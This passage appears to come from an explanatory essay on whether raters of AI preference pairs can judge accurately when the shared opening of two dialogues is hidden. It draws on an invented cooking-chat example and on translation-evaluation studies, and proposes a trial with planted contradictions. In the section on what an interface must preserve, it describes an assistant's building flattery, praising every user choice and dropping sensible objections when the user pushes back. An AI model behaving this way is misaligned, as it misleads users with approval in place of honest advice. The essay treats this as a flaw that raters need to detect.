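The prefix's own score, v(z), cancels out in the comparison, but how well each branch fits the prefix still affects the result unless both fit it equally well. In the cooking chat, suppose the torte recipe in A scores 8 points on its own and the sponge recipe in B scores 5, but the torte loses 10 points because of the nut allergy in message 2. A rater who reads only the branches puts A ahead by 3 points, while a rater who has also read message 2 puts it behind by 7.

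### When hiding the opening is safe

Hiding the prefix is safe for a given pair if a careful judge would pick the same winner without it. An interface can replace the prefix with shorter text, as long as that text keeps every fact that could reverse the preference.

The interface can leave out facts that affect only how strongly a rater prefers the winning dialogue, provided the developer records only which dialogue won. If the developer also drops weak preferences, as Anthropic did, those facts matter too, because leaving one out can turn a clear preference into a weak one that the developer then drops.

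Nobody can check the condition for a pair without reading the prefix, but a developer can consider how likely it is to hold for the quality that raters are judging. The table uses the cooking chat, with some further invented details.

| Quality judged | What in the opening could reverse the verdict | Example | What a replacement must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | A style the user asked for, or a term already in use | The user asked for short, plain instructions | Usually nothing, or the request about style |
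| Factual accuracy | Whatever "it" or "that" refers to | "That tin will fit your oven" is true only of some ovens | The messages that a claim relies on |
| Kept constraints | Any condition the user set | The nut allergy | Every condition still in force |
| Contradiction | Anything the assistant said earlier | The assistant ruled out recipes over an hour, then offers one | The assistant's claims and promises |
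| Flattery that builds up | The tone of many replies | The assistant has praised every choice so far | The replies themselves |

Flattery is the hardest to preserve because no single fact conveys it. If message 9 opens by calling the user's menu wonderful, a rater who starts there will take it for ordinary politeness. To recognize a habit, the rater has to know that the assistant said the same in messages 3, 5 and 7, and dropped a sensible objection when the user pushed back. Both transcripts contain the earlier praise, so it counts against neither, but one branch may continue the habit while the other breaks it.

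A branch sometimes repeats the missing fact. If the user had replied to the torte recipe with "But she can't have almonds", a rater who started at message 9 would have learned of the allergy. *Beyond Turing* (2019) measured how closely people agreed when judging a system's reply with and without the user's next message. Kappa was 0.36 when they saw only the preceding dialogue and 0.62 when they also saw the next message. The user's reaction may also make judgments more accurate when the user notices the problem. In the cooking chat, however, the user says thank you, which misleads the rater.

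### Higher agreement with lower accuracy

As an invented example of how hiding the prefix can affect labels, suppose the prefix decides the winner in 30% of pairs. Raters with full transcripts judge 60% of those pairs correctly, because they sometimes overlook the decisive message, and 85% of the other pairs. Raters who see only the branches judge none of the pairs that the prefix decides correctly, because the branch that breaks the user's earlier condition is always the more attractive one. They judge 90% of the other pairs correctly, because they have less to read and read it more closely.

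| | Full transcripts | Branches alone |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the prefix decides (30% of pairs) | 60% | 0% |
| Right on the other 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 78% | 63% |
| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 87% |

The accuracy figures are weighted averages, for example 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.775. If two raters' errors are independent, raters with full transcripts agree on 0.60² + 0.40² = 52% of the pairs where the prefix determines the right answer and on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the others. Raters who see only the branches all make the same mistake when the prefix determines the answer, so they agree on all of those pairs.

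A developer who measured only agreement would see kappa rise from 0.36 to 0.75 and would probably adopt the branches-only display. Adding raters with the saved time wouldn't fix the labels. In the cooking chat, three people can read the branches in the time one person needs to read both full transcripts, but in this illustration their majority vote would be right on 68% of pairs, ten points below one person who reads both transcripts in full.

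Hiding does pay when few pairs depend on the prefix. Let g be the accuracy it gains on ordinary pairs and d the accuracy it loses where the prefix decides. Hiding is then better if the share of pairs that depend on the prefix is less than

g / (g + d).

Here the threshold is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60), or about 8%. The zero in the table is an extreme assumption, since it means that raters who never saw message 2 never chose the safe cake. If they still chose it 30% of the time, d would be 0.30 and the threshold would be about 14%.

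### Full readers also miss things

One argument for the branches-only display is that raters with full transcripts often miss the decisive message too. If the raters with full transcripts in the illustration had been right on only 10% of the pairs where the correct choice depends on the prefix, the two displays would have been almost equally accurate, at 62.5% and 63%, and the branches would have taken far less time to read.

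Some evidence supports this reply. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) reports, as Smith and colleagues did, that later turns affect people's ratings of a whole dialogue more than earlier ones. It also compares outside raters, who could reread a dialogue, with the people who had held the spoken conversation. The outside raters' overall scores roughly followed the average of the scores for single turns, but the speakers' scores did not. The paper notes that a speaker can forget what was said, so taking part in a chat may protect a rater from forgetting less than it seems to.

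Still, a rater who overlooks a visible message can notice it next time, and a question or a mark on the screen can help. This isn't possible when the interface doesn't show the message.

### What happened when translators saw whole documents

Translation researchers have studied missing context for longer than dialogue researchers. In 2018, one group claimed, based on ratings of single sentences, that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to compare the same human and machine translations and choose one or declare a tie. Four judged which version expressed the Chinese more adequately, and four, who saw only the English, judged which was better written. They rated both single sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

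The table gives the share of verdicts, leaving out ties, that favoured the human translation.

| Question | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more adequate? | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Which is better English? | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

On adequacy, the translators had no significant preference when comparing single sentences, but significantly preferred the human versions when comparing whole articles. The difference between 46% and 58% is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although each translator's verdicts aren't fully independent. Agreement between translators was low, with kappas from 0.13 to 0.32.

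In one article about a new app, the human translator always called the app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine used three different names. Each name was plausible in its own sentence, so readers could notice the inconsistency only by comparing sentences.

This is an imperfect parallel to a shared prefix because the inconsistent names all appear in the machine's own text. A display that shows only the branches would still show any such inconsistency within a branch. A closer parallel is a fact that both candidates share and that determines which of them is right.

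*Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation* (Castilho, 2021) describes such a fact. Eight professional translators judged English sentences machine-translated into Brazilian Portuguese, some in isolation and some with the full text in view. One text was a speech by Michelle Obama at a London girls' school. The software translated her "Thank you so much" as *Muito obrigado*, the form a man uses, instead of *Muito obrigada*. Both translations share the same English speech, but the speech determines which one is correct, as message 2 does for the desserts.

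The translators who judged that sentence alone gave it full marks for meaning and fluency, although one remarked that only more context could settle the speaker's gender. Translators who had the full speech could find the error, but one of them still overlooked the context. The nearest sentence that clearly identifies the speaker as a girl comes 79 sentences earlier. An interface that showed only the last fifty messages would have left that sentence out.

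Agreement between the translators was not a reliable sign of missing context. When they ranked two machine translations, their average kappa on two sets of texts was 0.41 and 0.38 for isolated sentences, and 0.37 and 0.43 with the full text in view. Castilho suspects that people without context agree because they accept any fluent translation that might be right. The translators also said that judging with the full text in view was less tiring, though the study was too small for firm statistical conclusions.

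Raters agreed much less when they gave a single verdict on a whole document, with ranking kappas of −0.03 and 0.14. *On the Same Page?* (Castilho, 2020), an earlier experiment with five translators, also found lower agreement for whole documents, with ranking kappas of 0.22 and 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.29 for isolated sentences. Giving one verdict on two long transcripts is a similar task, so the labels will probably be noisy even when nothing is hidden. Asking about each turn while the full transcript stays on the screen, as Castilho recommends for sentences, might reduce the noise.

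### The cost of context, and what raters do with it

*On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz et al., 2021) compared two annual rounds of translation ratings. In 2019, evaluators saw one segment at a time, usually a sentence, and couldn't return to earlier ones. In 2020, they saw the whole document on one screen. The average time for a 200-segment task rose 68%, from 66 minutes in 2019 to 111 minutes in 2020.

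Evaluators agreed more about a document's overall score when they could see the whole document. Kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.33, with two scores counted as a match if they were within 15 points of each other. But kappa for the average of a document's segment scores fell from 0.43 to 0.39. The texts and translation systems also changed between the two years, so the layout may not explain all of these differences.

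Evaluators in 2020 could revise any segment score until they submitted the document, but they changed only 1.9% of the scores. This is a bad sign for designs that collapse the opening turns and rely on raters to expand them when in doubt.

In the most recent study, *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether raters' scores change when a document is deliberately spoiled. They built mixed documents in which successive segments came from different translation systems, so that names, terms and levels of politeness could change from one sentence to the next. Ten professional translators made 18,420 judgments of English-to-Korean translations, which included the mixed documents, ordinary documents and isolated segments. They marked errors and gave each segment a score out of 100.

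Ordinary documents averaged 86.1 points and mixed documents 86.9. Raters marked 2.31 errors per segment in the ordinary documents and 2.37 in the mixed ones. Both differences fell within the margins that Kim and colleagues had set in advance for calling two results equivalent.

The raters could probably see the difference, since similar raters could in a separate check. Three raters saw 102 pairs of passages, each with one ordinary and one mixed passage, and chose the one that read as the work of a single consistent translator. They picked the ordinary passage in 87.3% of trials. Kim and colleagues conclude that the rating method is at fault, because it shows raters the whole document but gives them nowhere to record a judgment about consistency.

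The contrast may also arise because raters saw the two passages together in the check but scored one document at a time in the main experiment. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, found that side-by-side marking raised agreement and exposed subtle errors that people missed when they judged translations one at a time. Raters of preference pairs already have this advantage.

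The inconsistency in the spoiled documents was also mild, since a change in politeness between sentences is awkward but harmless. Translators might have reacted more strongly to a contradiction in content, which the experiment did not test. Even so, the experiment suggests that restoring a dialogue's prefix may change very little if raters are asked only "Which is better?" An interface can add a question such as "Does either transcript contradict anything said earlier?"

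These studies tested different generations of software. The system in Läubli and colleagues' experiment translated each sentence separately, which made inconsistent names likely. In Kim and colleagues' ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, shared the top group with the human translator whether raters saw full documents or isolated segments. The older result about which translations are better is out of date, but getting raters to use context is still a problem.

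### Giving raters the same context for both replies

The nearest experiment on chatbots added context instead of removing it. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) started with vague requests, such as one for help with a first pumpkin pie. Language models then wrote follow-up questions and answers about the user's situation, such as any dietary restrictions. The same answers applied to both replies in a pair, so an interface can show or hide them like a shared prefix.

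Some human raters saw only the request and the two replies. Others also saw the answers, checked whether each reply satisfied each answer, and then gave an overall verdict. Three people judged each of 100 examples for each pair of models in each set-up. The table covers replies the models wrote without being given the answers, so the same kind of reply was judged with and without context. Each cell gives the share of comparisons each model won, and the rest were ties.

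| Models compared | People, no context | People, with context | Model judges, no context | Model judges, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 39–53 | 54–46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 47–47 | 45–55 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 55–39 | 47–53 |

The context reversed the ranking for model judges in two of the three comparisons and broke a near-tie in the other. Human raters favored the same model with or without it in all three, although Claude's lead over Llama shrank from 21 points to 9 as ties became more common.

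This is the best evidence that hiding shared context may not harm people's verdicts, but it applies to rankings of models and is of little use for judging individual pairs. If context reversed ten verdicts in favour of each model, the win rates would stay the same, but a developer training on the labels would have twenty wrong ones. The replies were also written without the context, so neither model could try to follow it.

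Agreement among human raters rose by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points when they had the context, but none of these increases was statistically significant. The increases are hard to interpret because agreement was measured as the share of raters who matched the majority, and three people guessing between two replies would average 75%. The study's figures were 66% to 75%, although raters could also declare a tie, which lowers the level expected from guessing.

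Malaviya and colleagues report agreement of 79% to 82% on examples where the two replies satisfied different numbers of the conditions. The row they compare this with seems to repeat the model judges' figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Raters with context also justified their choices less often by style, tone or length, which would be desirable in the cooking chat, where the torte is better presented.

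### Putting back what the branches need

One remedy is to link a passage such as "ground almonds" to the earlier turn it depends on and quote that turn beside it. The rater reads the user's own words and still makes the judgment.

A model would have to find the links, and it would miss some. Under the assumptions of the invented illustration, suppose the model finds the decisive message in a share r of the pairs that have one, and raters who see the link choose correctly 85% of the time. Branches with links would then be more accurate than full transcripts if

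0.3 × 0.85 × r + 0.7 × 0.90 > 0.775,

which means r has to be above 57%. That is a fairly low bar, partly because the illustration assumes that full readers miss so much. Adding the links to a display that also keeps the prefix on screen would be safer still.

The model should set links generously, because an unnecessary link takes a few seconds of the rater's time, while a missing one can lead to a wrong label. It should also search both branches for links equally thoroughly, because a link on only one side can bias the rater against that side before they start reading.

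A fixed list of the user's constraints is simpler. For the cooking chat, it would include the child's nut allergy, the number of guests, the budget and the size of the oven. Writing the list before the branches exist keeps it from favouring either one. Raters can then tick each condition for each branch before they choose, as Malaviya and colleagues' raters did.

People seem able to apply such lists. For *PairPref* (2026), two annotators independently judged whether a stated user preference applied in each of 400 situations. They agreed on 99.25% of them, with a kappa of 0.985. The situations were made for a benchmark and probably had clearer answers than real chats. Both annotators also had the preference in front of them, so the result shows only that a listed preference is easy to apply, not that raters would notice one in a long conversation.

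Writing the list takes time, but less per pair when several pairs share an opening, as they do in branching conversations. The eight shared messages in the cooking chat take 3.3 minutes to read. If ten pairs share them, that is 20 seconds of reading per pair, plus the time spent writing the list.

The list covers one row of the earlier table well and the others poorly. It wouldn't include the assistant's own promises unless its author thought to add them, and no list can show that flattery is growing. Constraints also change. If the user says in message 6 that the doctor has cleared the child to eat almonds, raters using a list made only from message 2 would reject an acceptable torte.

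The third option is an audit, in which careful readers go through the full transcripts for a random sample of pairs and the developer counts how many verdicts change. This corrects only the sampled labels, but it estimates the share of pairs that depend on the earlier turns, which the developer needs to know when deciding whether to hide them. If the true share is 8%, a sample of 200 pairs will usually give an estimate between 4% and 12%. At ten minutes a pair, the audit takes about 33 hours.

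Some verdicts would change on a second judgment even without the prefix. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged again after three days chose the same side only 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called a reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. An audit that only counted changes could therefore attribute ordinary inconsistency to the hidden prefix. It would help to have some readers judge the branches twice without the prefix, to measure that inconsistency, and to ask anyone whose verdict changes after reading the prefix which message was responsible.

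### A trial with planted contradictions

No published trial seems to compare showing raters only the branches of two dialogues with showing them the full dialogues. Siro and colleagues found that labels changed with the amount of history on screen, but they used single replies. The other experiments above used translations or one-off requests.

Such a trial could borrow the idea of a deliberately altered document from Kim and colleagues. Each test item would have two versions of the opening, both followed by the same two branches. In one version of the cooking chat, message 2 would mention the nut allergy, making the sponge the right choice. In the other, it would say that the child loves chocolate, making the torte the right choice.

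Raters who see only the branches get the same screen for both versions of the opening. The correct choice differs between the versions, so these raters' average accuracy across the two is 50% whatever they choose. If raters who also see the opening do better than that, they must have used it. No rater should judge both versions, because seeing the opening change would reveal the purpose of the test.

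The planted flaws should vary in kind and in how far back the decisive message is. Some branches would break a condition the user set, some would contradict the assistant's earlier advice, and some would continue a run of flattery. The decisive message could come two turns before the split in some items and thirty in others, since the speech example suggests that distance matters. Experts who read everything, without flags or lists, would confirm the right answer for each version, and the researchers would drop any items the experts disagree on.

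The full display should show the shared opening once, above the two branches. Raters would get their usual instructions, with no mention of consistency. Most pairs should contain no planted inconsistency, so that raters don't start looking for them.

The size of the trial depends mostly on the ordinary pairs. Telling 85% accuracy from 90% with the usual 80% power takes about 680 verdicts per display, so 700 verdicts on ordinary pairs and 300 on planted pairs would be reasonable for each. With transcripts as long as the cooking chat, 1,000 verdicts would take about 111 hours with the full display and 56 hours with branches alone. At the $40 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid their translators, the comparison would cost about $6,700. The trial would need somewhat more verdicts than this, because verdicts from the same rater aren't independent.

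At the end of the session, raters could judge a few new pairs and answer a direct question about whether either branch goes against the opening. If they answer correctly but had chosen the wrong branches earlier, the interface needs to ask the question. If they can't answer it even with the opening on the screen, they probably need links or a list of constraints. Testing each of these versions of the display would take another 1,000 verdicts.

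The researchers should also decide beforehand how small a loss they would treat as no loss. Kim and colleagues set this threshold at three points on their 100-point scale. The claim that machine translation had reached human quality rested on finding no significant difference between the two, but a difference appeared when raters judged the same translations as whole articles.

The researchers chose the 30% share of planted pairs, so the trial's overall accuracy figures wouldn't carry over to a developer's own data. The gain on ordinary pairs (g) and the loss on planted ones (d) would be more useful. The developer can calculate g / (g + d) and compare it with the share of pairs that an audit finds to depend on the opening.
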